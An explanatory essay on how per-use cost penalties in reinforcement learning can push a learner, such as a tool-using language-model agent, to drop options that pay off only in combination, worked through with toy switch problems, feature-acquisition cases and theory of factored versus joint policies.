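# How cost penalties in reinforcement learning make a learner discard useful options

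## Charging a learner for the resources it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program makes choices, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number, and training adjusts the program so that choices with good scores become more common. Designers often want the program to succeed without using too many resources, so they subtract something from the score each time it uses one, such as a web search, a second of computing time or a unit of battery charge. This subtraction is called a cost penalty. It often works as intended, but sometimes the program learns to stop using a resource it needed, even though the benefit of using it outweighed the penalty.

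A question-answering agent, a language model that can act as well as write, might have a search engine and a Python interpreter, the same two kinds of tool used in *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). A user asks it how much faster the population of greater Lisbon grew per year than that of greater Porto between the last two censuses. The model may misremember the census figures, and it is unreliable at calculating compound growth rates. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes both weaknesses, knowledge that stops at the training data and imprecise computation, among the reasons for giving models tools. The agent needs both tools to answer correctly, because searching alone gets it the right figures but a botched calculation, and running code alone gets it an exact calculation on the wrong figures.

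Early in training, the agent seldom searches and runs code in the same attempt, so most attempts that include a search still end in a wrong answer. If every call carries a small penalty, these failed attempts score slightly lower than failed attempts with no calls. Training therefore makes the agent search less often, and it makes the agent run code less often for the same reason. After enough rounds, the agent makes no calls and answers wrongly from memory. The designers did not want this, and it is a poor result by their own scoring rule, because the reward for a right answer is much larger than the combined penalty for the two calls.

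The example is invented, but people who train such agents worry about a similar problem. Chen and colleagues warn that strong penalties early in training may discourage exploration and produce a policy that avoids tools instead of one that uses them when they help. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-PO* that any penalty on calls has the degenerate solution of making none, and they describe a comparison run that ended up there. Both warnings are about tools in general. The Lisbon case suggests that a learner may be especially likely to discard tools that need each other.

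### Policies, rewards and advantages

A policy is the rule the learner uses to choose its next step. It usually assigns a probability to each possible step, based on the question and everything that has happened so far. In a language-model agent, the network is the policy, and training changes the policy by adjusting the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it.

One complete attempt at a task, sampled from the current policy, is a rollout. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, describe a typical one. The model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result, and goes round again until it receives a signal to stop or reaches a limit, in their case fifty turns. The reward is the number that the scoring rule hands out, either at each step or only at the end. The return is the sum of the rewards over the rollout. Textbooks usually discount later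 rewards, so that the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with γ somewhere between 0 and 1. In a short task with one score at the end the discounting hardly matters, and the return is simply that score less any charges along the way.

Most work on tool-using agents trains them with policy gradient methods. The gradient of the expected return is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average return fastest. Nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, so these methods estimate it from a sample of rollouts. They raise the probability of the choices made in rollouts that did better than average and lower the probability of those made in rollouts that did worse.

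"Average" here needs a definition, and two terms supply it. The baseline is a reference score, roughly what the current policy would ordinarily have got. The advantage is the return minus the baseline. In the theory the definition is exact. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, define the advantage of an action as the expected return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards, minus the expected return from following the policy throughout. With that in hand, the update from a single choice is

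change in parameters ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(choice)

where π(choice) is the probability that the policy gave to the choice, and ∇ log π(choice) is the direction that makes the choice more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters that way, a negative advantage moves them the opposite way, and a zero advantage leaves them where they were.

The baseline is often the mean score of several rollouts on the same question. Suppose an agent makes four attempts and gets one right, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the advantages are +0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. Su and colleagues use a method that also divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43 here, which gives group-normalised advantages of roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Every choice within a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage, whether or not the choice affected the outcome.

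A procedure that improves a policy by small steps can get stuck at a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy is better. It is like a walker on top of a low hill who would have to go down before climbing a higher one. Answering the Lisbon question from memory could be a local optimum if searching a little more adds a penalty and no benefit while the agent almost never runs code, and running code a little more does the same while it almost never searches.

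Agarwal and colleagues note that the expected return is in general not a concave function of the parameters, so it may have more than one peak. They also note that researchers had long taken for granted only a guarantee of reaching a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. They show that gradient ascent does approach the best policy if the policy has a separate adjustable number for every action in every situation, the gradients are exact, and training starts from situations varied enough to cover those that a best policy would meet. Learning by small steps therefore doesn't automatically lead to a local optimum, and whether it does depends a lot on how the policy is built and which situations training covers.

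### The penalised objective

With a cost penalty in place, the quantity that training tries to make large is

J = E[task reward] − λ·E[cost]

Here E is the average over rollouts of the current policy. The task reward might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the cost might be the number of tool calls. The penalty coefficient λ sets how much reward the learner loses for each unit of the resource it uses. At λ = 0.1, a correct answer reached with two calls scores 0.8, and a wrong answer given without any calls scores 0.

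With that penalty, a right answer that took ten calls also scores 0. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of tie in *Act Wisely*, where they write the objective as a task reward plus a weighted term for sparing use of tools. Once the two terms are added together, a correct attempt with wasteful calls can score the same as a wrong attempt with few calls, which leaves no training signal to separate them.

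The simplest penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward for every call to a resource, whatever the result. *Translate-R1* (2026), on agents that can call a translation tool, calls this a flat penalty and notes that it applies equally to languages where the model needs the tool and languages where it does not. Penalties can also differ by resource. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) sets them at 0.08 for a web search, 0.10 for running code, 0.12 for interrupting the user with a question and 0 for using no tool. It adds the tool penalty to the penalties for any memory the agent looked up and for the style of response, and a weight λ sets how much the total counts against the reward.

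The penalty for using a combination of resources is the sum of the penalties for its parts, but the benefit need not be the sum of their separate benefits. In the Lisbon case, neither tool is useful alone, but using both produces a right answer.

Designers have good reasons for wanting the second term. As *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out, a reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalize needless calls as long as the answer is right. Needless calls can also spoil the answer. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), which studies agents that use chemistry tools, a policy trained with no penalty for surplus calls called tools repeatedly and mostly exhausted its allowance before answering.

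The most obvious resource to charge for is money. Outside services often bill per use, and Su and colleagues convert the text that each model reads and writes into dollars at commercial prices. Ye and colleagues add that a call keeps adding to the expense after it finishes, because its result stays in the model's working text and the model processes it again on every later turn. Another resource is latency, the time a user spends waiting. Calls to outside services tend to run one after another, as Yan and colleagues stress, so two agents with equally good answers can differ greatly in speed. Su and colleagues penalize elapsed time separately from money.

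Machines that move can also be penalized for energy use and wear. In *Identifying Reusable Early-Life Options*, simulated robots learn to walk under different limits on battery consumption, and a designer might also penalize a robot arm for sudden movements that wear out its joints. Other penalties are for safety, such as a deduction each time a vehicle comes too close to a pedestrian. But a penalty lets the vehicle trade near misses for punctuality, which few people would accept. A designer who wants no such trade can instead set a constraint, which limits how often near misses may happen.

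Some methods account for resource use without subtracting a penalty. Su and colleagues give zero to any rollout that fails, so money and time affect only how the successful rollouts rank against each other. Ye and colleagues multiply the value of the outcome by an efficiency factor. The subtracted penalty is still the natural place to start because it shows the problem in its simplest form.

### Options that need each other

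Here, "option" has its everyday meaning of any choice open to the learner, such as a tool, an action or an item on a list. In reinforcement learning, the word can also mean a course of action lasting several steps. Harb, Bacon and colleagues use this technical sense in *When Waiting Is Not an Option*, and they also attach a cost to options, so the two senses are easy to confuse. Options are complementary when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

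The hypothesis to be tested is that a cost penalty puts complementary options at a particular disadvantage during training. The learner incurs the penalty every time it uses such an option, but it benefits only when the other necessary choices are in place, and early in training they usually aren't.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the agent attempts the Lisbon question four times in one group of rollouts. In two attempts it answers from memory, in one it only searches, and in one it only runs code. All four answers are wrong. Without a penalty, all four score 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. With the penalty, the scores are 0, 0, −0.1 and −0.1 and the mean is −0.05, so each answer from memory has an advantage of +0.05 and each attempt with a tool has an advantage of −0.05. The update therefore makes the policy less likely to use either tool. This correctly discourages calling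 one tool alone, which is a waste, but it also makes the useful pair of calls less likely to occur next time.

The policy may still learn to use the pair. If one of the answers from memory is replaced with an attempt that searches, runs code and gets the right answer, that attempt scores 0.8 after the penalties for both calls. The group's mean rises to 0.15, so the successful attempt has an advantage of +0.65, large enough to outweigh many small deductions. Whether these rare large gains outweigh the frequent small losses depends on the size of the penalty, on how often the full combination comes up by chance, and on whether the policy can raise the probability of the pair without also raising the probability of each call on its own.

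Cost penalties can still work. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) reports that one method with a tool-use penalty trains models to make fewer redundant calls without giving up correct answers. Despite their warnings, Chen and colleagues found that a moderate penalty improved their agents' performance, while overly large ones caused problems. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a sensible division of roles, in which reinforcement learning teaches a small model to string queries together and the penalty determines how much each query lowers the reward. It also warns that a very large penalty can begin to count against some successful attempts.

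Many discarded options are also worth discarding, because an option may contribute nothing or less than it costs. When Ye and colleagues reviewed their agents' work step by step, they found that most attempts contained calls the agents could have deleted or merged without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. If each call in the Lisbon case cost 0.6, the two calls would cost 1.2 and earn a reward of 1, so answering from memory would be the right policy under the objective as written. Anyone who disliked that outcome would be disagreeing with the cost set for each call.

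A learner can stop using an option even when there is no penalty for using it. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that ordinary training drove tool use towards zero in agents that reason about images, while their accuracy improved. Agents trained without the tools ended up less accurate, so the tools apparently helped during training even though the finished agents hardly used them.

A falling count of calls is therefore weak evidence by itself that the learner discarded an option prematurely. Discarding is premature only if some combination that includes the option would have earned more reward than it incurred in penalties, and training drove the option's probability towards zero before the learner had tried that combination often enough to find out.

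## A toy problem with two options that pay only together

The Lisbon example is too complicated to calculate exactly, but two switches, A and B, are enough to reproduce its difficulty. On each attempt, the learner independently turns A on with probability p and B on with probability q. It earns a reward of v if both switches are on and nothing otherwise. Each switch that is on incurs a penalty of c, whether or not the other is on. Training can change only p and q. Like the Lisbon example, this one is invented.

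Both switches are on in a fraction p·q of attempts, and the average number of switches on is p + q, so the average score is

J = v·p·q − c(p + q)

If v = 1 and c = 0.3, an attempt scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 with both switches on, −0.3 with only one on, and 0 with both off. The best policy is to turn both on every time.

A learner that improves by small steps never makes that comparison. It responds only to the slopes of J, which show how the average score changes when p or q changes slightly:

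slope in p = v·q − c

slope in q = v·p − c

Raising p turns A on more often. Each extra time A is on always subtracts c from the reward, but adds v only if B is also on, which happens in a fraction q of attempts. With v = 1 and c = 0.3, training therefore lowers p whenever q is below 0.3, and lowers q whenever p is below 0.3.

The quantity v·q − c is the marginal value of A, meaning the expected reward with A on minus the expected reward with A off, while everything else follows the current policy. The average score is q − 0.3 − 0.3q if A is always on and −0.3q if A is always off. The difference is q − 0.3, which matches the formula. A's marginal value therefore depends on q, even though A itself does not change. It is −0.1 at q = 0.2, 0.2 at q = 0.5, and 0.7 at q = 1.

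### Two starts, two endings

Suppose each training step adds half the slope to each probability, and p and q must both stay between 0 and 1. The two runs below differ only in their starting values of p and q.

| Step | Low start: p and q | Average score | High start: p and q | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.080 | 0.5 | −0.050 |
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.068 | 0.6 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.075 | −0.039 | 0.75 | 0.113 |
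| 3 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.400 |

The average score rises until each run settles, even in the run that goes wrong. From the low start, the training curve rises steadily from −0.08 to 0 and then levels off. This is a local optimum, because both slopes are −0.3 when both switches are off.

The runs use the exact slopes, as if the learner could average over infinitely many attempts. The low start still falls to zero, so chance is not the cause, and more data per step would not prevent it.

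The two probabilities need not start equal. If training adjusts them directly and in small steps, both switches end up on when p + q starts above 0.6, and both end up off when it starts below 0.6. For instance, from p = 0.7 and q = 0.1, p falls at first because B is seldom on, but q rises quickly because A is often on, and after a while both rise. If every starting pair were equally likely, 18% of them would lead to both switches being off.

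Without the penalty (c = 0), the slopes are q and p, which are never negative, so training never pushes either switch down. Even from p = q = 0.01, both probabilities climb to 1 in twelve steps of the same kind. A learner that starts at exactly zero stays there because both slopes are zero, but a learner that starts with both probabilities above zero escapes. In this problem, the penalty therefore creates the bad local optimum. It also determines how wide a range of starting points leads there, because the threshold for each probability is c/v. In the Lisbon case, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 per call, the threshold would be 0.1 if the agent chose its two tools independently.

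The slope near zero doesn't reflect the prize of 0.4 because earning it requires two rare events to happen together. If the learner raises both probabilities from 0 to 0.01, the pair comes up once in 10,000 attempts and adds 0.0001 to the average score, while the penalties subtract 0.006. With smaller steps, the gain is even smaller relative to the penalties. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) gives the general version of this argument. If a policy makes independent draws and training raises the probability of a new action from zero to a tiny amount d, a sequence that needs the action m times has a probability of at most dᵐ. When m is 2 or more, that term contributes nothing to the slope at zero.

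Their own example has no switches, which suggests that the difficulty is not limited to this toy problem. A system is in a left state or a right state. Changing state costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 per step, and staying on the right costs nothing. The policy moves right with the same probability θ in both states because it cannot tell them apart. Always moving right has a total discounted cost of 1.2, against 5.4 for always moving left. But a small increase from θ = 0 raises the total cost, because a single move to the right costs 2 and the policy then almost certainly moves straight back, which costs another 2. The total cost peaks at a θ of about 0.32, and a learner that starts below the peak ends up always moving left.

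### More than two switches

With n switches, all of which have to be on, the average score is v times the product of all the probabilities, minus c times their sum. The marginal value of one switch is v times the product of the other n − 1 probabilities, minus c. If every switch has the same probability p, the slope is positive only when

p > (c/v)^(1/(n−1))

For two switches this gives c/v again. For five switches with c/v = 0.1 it gives about 0.56. With v = 1 and every switch starting at probability 0.5, the other four are all on in one attempt out of 16, so using the fifth switch adds 0.0625 to the average reward but incurs a penalty of 0.1. Training therefore pushes all five probabilities down to zero, although using the full set would give a net reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This happens even though the learner starts out using the full set, and receiving its reward, about once in 32 attempts.

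The table below keeps the total penalty for the full set at 0.5, so the net reward for using the full set is also 0.5 in every row. A higher total penalty therefore can't explain any failure of larger sets in the table.

| Switches needed | Penalty per switch | Probability each switch must exceed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
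| 20 | 0.025 | 0.82 |

The threshold rises even though the penalty per switch falls. Even with a penalty of only 0.025 per switch and a reward of 1, a learner that needs twenty switches has to start with each of them on more than four-fifths of the time. A learner that starts with each of ten switches on half the time keeps them only if the penalty per switch is below 1/512 of the reward.

All of this assumes the learner draws each switch separately. The slopes are different for a joint policy, which gives each combination of switch settings its own probability.

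### Independent options, substitutes and overpriced pairs

A falling probability is sometimes exactly what a designer should hope for, so it is worth being strict about which cases count as the problem. Let V(S) be the expected task reward with the set of options S in use, before penalties, counted from what the learner earns with none of them. Two options A and B are complementary when

V(A and B) > V(A) + V(B)

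The two switches are worth 1 together and 0 each alone, and 1 > 0 + 0, so they are complementary. A larger set is complementary in the same sense when it is worth more than the sum of its members' separate values. Subtracting the penalties doesn't change the result, because the same amount comes off both sides. In *Value of Information Lattice*, Bilgic and Getoor (2014) write the inequality for medical tests and other measurements with their prices already subtracted.

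Suppose that each switch gives a reward of a when it is on alone and that the two together give 2a + s. The marginal value of A is then a + s·q − c. The two options are complements if s is positive, independent if s is zero, and substitutes, meaning that they do much the same job, if s is negative.

| Case | One on pays | Both on pay | c | Marginal value of A | Best policy | Result from p = q = 0.2 |
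|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | q − 0.3 | both on, 0.4 | both off |
| Independent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | both on, 0.4 | both on |
| Substitutes | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 − q | one on, 0.7 | one on |
| Overpriced complements | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | q − 0.6 | both off, 0 | both off |

The learner comes to use both switches when their rewards are independent. With the same penalty, the pair still earns a net 0.4 when both are on, but A adds a net 0.2 whether B is on or off, so both probabilities rise from any starting point. If the reward for each switch were only 0.2, both probabilities would fall, which would be correct because neither reward would cover its penalty.

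Substitutes do lead the learner to drop an option. From 0.2, both probabilities climb towards 0.7, and then any small difference grows until one switch is always on and the other always off. With exact slopes, probabilities that start equal stay balanced at 0.7, but sampling noise would tip a real learner one way or the other. Dropping the switch is not a loss, because although it would earn a reward of 1 on its own, it adds nothing when the other is on and incurs the 0.3 penalty.

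At c = 0.6 the learner is right to turn both options off, as in the Lisbon case with calls at the same price. But if it starts at p = q = 0.7, above the threshold of 0.6, both probabilities rise to 1 and it loses 0.2 on every attempt. Neither slope reverses this, because turning off either option alone would save 0.6 but lose the whole reward of 1. Complementarity can therefore make a learner keep a bad combination, as well as prevent it from adopting a good one.

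The same formula covers options that have some value alone, which is probably the usual case. If a is at least c, each option's value alone covers its penalty, and the trap disappears. If a is smaller, B's probability has to exceed (c − a)/s before A is worth using. A search engine that sometimes answers a question without any calculation therefore has a lower threshold than one that never does.

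### Measurements that are informative only together

Active feature acquisition is a close relative of the switch problem. A program has to classify a case, such as a patient, but it starts with few or no measurements, and each one it takes has a cost. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) defines the task as choosing which measurement to take next and when to stop and predict, trading accuracy against the total cost of the measurements. *Classification with Costly Features using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trains an agent that receives −λ times the price of each measurement it takes, which is the subtracted penalty with a separate price for each resource.

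In the standard hard case, the program has to say whether two hidden coins landed on different sides, a relation that computer scientists call XOR. Seeing only one coin leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, so the program has to see both to know the answer. If a right answer earns 1 and each look subtracts 0.1, the average score is 0.5 for a blind guess, 0.4 for a guess after one look, and 0.8 for an answer after two. Measured relative to the blind guess, this is the same problem as the two switches, with v = 0.5 and c = 0.1.

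Many acquisition methods are greedy. They score each measurement by itself, take the best one, and repeat until no score is positive. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, analyses a rule that scores a measurement by the information it is expected to give about the answer, minus λ times its cost. For the coins, each measurement alone gives no information, so its score is −λ times its cost and the rule stops at once. The two together would score log 2 − λ(c₁ + c₂), where log 2 is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. This score is positive when λ is small enough. Bilgic and Getoor had already warned that a greedy policy "can prematurely stop acquisition" in such a case.

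The greedy rule is given the true probabilities and learns nothing, so its only mistake is failing to look ahead. In terms of the switches, it calculates the marginal value of A as if q were 0. A learner trained by policy gradient uses the q of its current policy, so, unlike the greedy rule, it will favor A if it already uses B often enough. When q is close to zero, both methods give A nearly the same value.

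Less extreme cases than the coins behave similarly. Bingham also considers a quantity that is the sum of two independent measurements and some noise, all with the same variance. Either measurement alone gives 0.203 units of information, and the two together give 0.549, more than twice as much. With a penalty of 0.25 units per measurement, one alone would give a net loss of 0.047 and the pair a net gain of 0.049, so the greedy rule would again choose neither.

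Two measurements can be complementary and still not be worth taking. In a small example from Bilgic and Getoor, a wrong classification costs 50 and two measurements cost 5 and 10. The example's probabilities imply that the cheaper measurement alone reduces the expected cost of errors by 1.2, the more expensive one alone by nothing, and both together by 5.4. The measurements are therefore complements, but they cost 15 together, so the right decision is to measure nothing.

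A measurement can also be valuable only because it shows what to measure next. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) gives an example in which one feature is a pointer to the feature that holds the answer. A score based only on each feature's own relation to the answer never ranks the pointer first. In *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) describe such cases in terms of planning depth. A method of depth 1 is myopic because it counts only the immediate benefit of a measurement, while a deeper method also counts the measurements that follow. Depth 2 is enough for the two coins, but Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani's method uses the full depth because nobody knows in advance how far ahead the benefit lies.

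A short-sighted program may still be accurate but acquire more features than it needs. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes an artificial dataset in which a context feature indicates which block of ten other features matters. With three blocks, no noise and equal feature costs, the paper's formulas show that the myopic rule acquires 5.69 features on average and the best policy 3.25, both with perfect accuracy. Reinforcement learning can find the context feature, but not reliably. In the paper's tests with five blocks, one such method learned to acquire it consistently, though not always first, and another never acquired it. Those runs had a fixed budget and no cost penalty, so a penalty cannot explain the failure, which Schütz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

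An obvious response is to score pairs as well as single measurements. Li, Bouma and Dhali (2026) ran a controlled test of this in *When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?*, using one special pair of features, which cost 1 and 5, among 22 others. They varied the pair's effect from two separate contributions to pure XOR, where either feature alone is worthless. With pure XOR and a budget of 8, their method acquired both features every time and beat three other methods by an average of 7.7 percentage points in accuracy. Without the pair scores, it did worse than the others. With a budget of 5, too small for the pair, it usually acquired only the feature that cost 5. Blocking pairs that exceeded the budget removed that loss.

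It is much less certain how often real problems contain such pairs. Li and colleagues found that pair scores added little on most of the real datasets they tried, and Schütz and colleagues concluded that planning ahead helps only a little on many real datasets. Bingham generated 600 small random problems with unequal prices and found the greedy rule exactly optimal on 97.3% of them. I would not rely much on that last figure for agents with tools, because random problems rarely contain a strong XOR, whereas designers often give an agent tools so that it can combine them.

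Evidence from hospital records weakly suggests the opposite. Bingham ran nine existing acquisition methods on a diagnosis task with 21 conditions and real test prices. Seven of them stopped early in at least 87.5% of cases, most after buying almost no tests. A myopic rule does this when no single test is worth its price. But Bingham did not check whether the seven methods had scored every test below its price, and nobody had tuned them for those prices. The methods would also stop early if the tests were individually weak and no pair was complementary. Bilgic and Getoor provide more direct evidence from five smaller medical datasets, where they compared a greedy policy with one that first looks for the best set of tests. They found that the greedy policy often held back from buying tests, which they attribute to its failure to account for the combined value of several tests.

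## Policies that choose each option separately

The learner in the two-switch problem has a factored policy, which means that it chooses the setting of each switch independently. The probability of a combination is therefore the product of the probabilities of its parts. A joint policy assigns a separate probability to every combination. With two switches, a factored policy has two numbers to adjust, p and q. A joint policy has four probabilities, for both on, only A on, only B on and both off, but only three can be adjusted freely because the four must add up to 1.

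Two policies can use each switch equally often and still score differently. At p = q = 0.2, the factored policy turns both switches on in 4% of attempts and exactly one on in 32%. A joint policy could turn both on in 20% of attempts and neither on in the other 80%. Each switch is on equally often under both policies, so the penalties subtract the same 0.12 from each average score. But the joint policy earns the reward five times as often, so it scores 0.08 instead of −0.08.

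A factored policy can't represent that second pattern. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a diet. Suppose the best diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. If one component picks the drink and another independently picks the food, with the same overall frequencies, 9% of meals are vodka with cereal and another 9% are milk with pickles.

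This limitation rarely matters for the best policy. When the score is an average, no mixture of combinations can beat the best single combination in it, and a factored policy can choose that combination every time by setting each probability to 0 or 1. *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* (2022) proves a version of this for teams of agents. For any joint policy in which the agents' choices depend on one another, there is a policy with independent choices that has the same value in every state. In the two-switch problem, the factored learner can represent the best policy, p = q = 1, but has difficulty reaching it by small steps.

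### Training on whole combinations

For a joint policy with v = 1 and c = 0.3, the average score is

J = 0.4·P(both on) − 0.3·P(only A on) − 0.3·P(only B on)

J is linear because it never multiplies probabilities together, so it has no lower local maxima where a learner could get stuck. At the low start from the previous section, the average score is −0.08. Turning both switches on therefore has an advantage of 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.48, leaving both off has an advantage of 0.08, and turning on either switch alone has an advantage of −0.22. The advantage of turning both on stays positive until the policy does so every time, because the average score is below the highest score as long as the policy sometimes chooses anything else.

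The run below starts from the same policy as the run in which the factored learner learned to turn both switches off. Each step adds half the slope to each of the four probabilities, then moves to the nearest set of nonnegative probabilities that add up to 1. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method, projected gradient ascent, converges to the best policy.

| Step | Both on | Exactly one on | Both off | Average score |
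|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 | −0.080 |
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.07 | 0.665 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.280 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |

The first step raises the probability of the pair and lowers the probability of each switch alone, which a factored policy can't do from this starting point. When a factored learner raises p at q = 0.2, four-fifths of the extra uses of A are without the other switch.

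The bad local optimum in this problem therefore occurs only with both the penalty and the factoring. The factored learner ended up with both switches on from any start above zero when there was no penalty, and a learner without the factoring ends up with both on even with the penalty.

A complication arises when the policy computes its probabilities with a softmax, as neural networks usually do. A softmax gives each choice a number called a logit, takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by their sum. The slope for a logit is then the probability of that choice multiplied by its advantage. At the low start, this is 0.04 × 0.48 = 0.019 for both on and 0.64 × 0.08 = 0.051 for both off. The logit for both on always rises in this problem, but here the logit for both off rises faster. The probability of both on therefore dips slightly before it grows.

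The same scaling can make learning very slow. Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax training eventually reaches the best policy, but they give no limit on how long it takes. They warn that the gradient can become vanishingly small near a bad policy that almost always makes the same choice. The natural policy gradient, which corrects for the scaling, comes within any given distance of the best score in a number of updates that doesn't depend on how many choices there are.

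### One learner and several agents

Much of the theory of factored policies comes from research on teams, in which each agent chooses its own action and all of them receive the same reward. Peshkin and colleagues show why it also applies to a single learner that chooses its options separately. Their first theorem is that two ways of training a factored policy make identical updates. In one, a central program adjusts every component. In the other, each component is a separate agent that adjusts only its own parameters and doesn't know what the others chose.

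Putting switches A and B under the control of one program does nothing to coordinate them if the policy is still factored. In a factored policy, if A's setting is chosen with probability p and B's with probability q, the whole decision has probability p·q. A policy gradient update uses the logarithm of that probability, which is log p + log q. A's parameters affect only the first term and B's only the second, so each set of parameters gets the same update whether one program trains both sets or each is trained separately. This requires the two methods to start from the same parameters, update both sets at the same time and use the same rollouts.

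According to the second theorem, every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient training of a factored policy. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can improve the result by changing its own policy alone. The equilibrium is strict if every such change makes the result worse. Keeping both switches off is a strict Nash equilibrium because turning on either one alone lowers the score from 0 to −0.3. Keeping both on is another because turning off either one lowers the score from 0.4 to −0.3.

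The published proof has a small gap because it only considers changes by one agent at a time. For example, the function −x² − y² + 3xy falls if either x or y moves away from zero alone, but rises if they increase together. The gap doesn't affect the switch example, because both slopes are −0.3 when both switches are off, so any combination of small enough increases lowers the score.

The third theorem states that the converse fails, because some local optima are not Nash equilibria. Peshkin and colleagues construct a case in which the score has two peaks as one agent's parameter varies, and training settles on the lower one. That agent could raise the score by changing its own parameter, but only if the change were large. The two-switch problem has no such points, because with q fixed, the score is a straight line in p. If a large change in p would raise the score, a small change in the same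 direction would too. A learner there gets stuck only where raising the score would require changing both probabilities.

### Why a penalty is worse than a risk

Peshkin and colleagues also test factored learners on a game where they first move toward a poor outcome and then recover. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 5 whatever happens next, and a risky branch. On the risky branch, both agents choose a or b without seeing the other's choice. The team gets 10 if the choices match and −10 if they don't.

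If the agents match with probability m, the risky branch is worth

10m − 10(1 − m) = 20m − 10

which exceeds 5 only when m is above 0.75. Agents that choose at random match half the time, so the risky branch is worth 0 and the first agent learns to play safe. Once it always does, the second agent's choice between a and b no longer affects anything, and there is no slope to push it towards either. Any policy in which the first agent plays safe and the second chooses a between 25% and 75% of the time is a Nash equilibrium. Even if the first agent then switched to the risky branch and played the likelier match, the two would match at most 75% of the time.

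In a typical training run, the agents moved towards this outcome at first, but across ten runs the average payoff always ended close to the maximum of 10. The paper attributes the recovery to the softmax, which keeps every probability above zero. The first agent therefore still takes the risky branch now and then, and those visits give the second agent a slight incentive to settle on one action. Once the second agent has settled firmly enough, the risky branch becomes the better choice and the first agent returns to it.

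The same mechanism doesn't help a learner escape the bad equilibrium in the two-switch problem. In the game, the second agent can settle on an action without a penalty. The safe branch is a Nash equilibrium that isn't strict, so a learner can drift away from it without losing reward. In the two-switch problem, a cost penalty on every use makes the bad equilibrium strict, so training pushes the learner back to it. When A is rarely on, B's penalty keeps its slope close to −0.3, and occasional use of A makes that slope only slightly less negative.

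Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, study the same kind of trap in teams. In their simplest example, two agents each choose a or b and share a reward of 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. If p and q are their probabilities of choosing a, the average reward is

J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

This is the two-switch problem with v = 3 and c = 1, plus a constant of 1. Choosing a carries no penalty, but an agent that chooses a when the other chooses b loses the reward of 1 for matching on b. A lost reward can therefore have the same effect as a penalty, so this kind of bad local optimum can appear in training without a cost penalty. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a central learner with a probability for each of the four combinations has a linear objective and no bad local optimum.

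A proof using a second, more complex example shows that a softmax doesn't prevent the trap. Each agent can stay at home, where it earns 1 per step, or go to a waiting place, where it earns nothing. If both agents are waiting, each has a 90% chance of moving on to a place with a reward of 10. An agent that waits alone usually keeps waiting. The team earns an average of 6.18 per step when both agents leave home at every opportunity, and 1.87 when both stay. Yet if both start with a low enough probability of leaving, softmax training with exact gradients drives both probabilities towards zero. The result doesn't include a threshold for these starting probabilities, so it establishes that the trap exists but not how often a learner would fall into it.

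*Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022) gives a more general result about where such training can end. If every agent sees the full state and the agents' parameters eventually settle, the agents reach a Nash equilibrium in a class of games that includes all those with a shared reward. This rules out the points in Peshkin and colleagues' third theorem, where one agent could improve alone, but it doesn't rule out both switches off. Chen, Zhang and Doan score an outcome by dividing the team's value by the best value any factored policy could achieve. This ratio is about 0.30 for the agents who stay at home and 0 for both switches off.

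### Choices tied together across time

A policy can also be factored across time. In DeWeese and Qu's left-right example, where changing sides costs 2 and staying on the left costs 1, the policy draws each move independently of the last, with the same probability θ of moving right each time.

The previous section's costs for the two extreme policies are based on a discount factor of 0.8 and a 60% chance of starting on the left. Always moving left costs 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 from the left and 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 from the right, for an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4. Always moving right costs 2 from the left and nothing from the right, for an average of 1.2.

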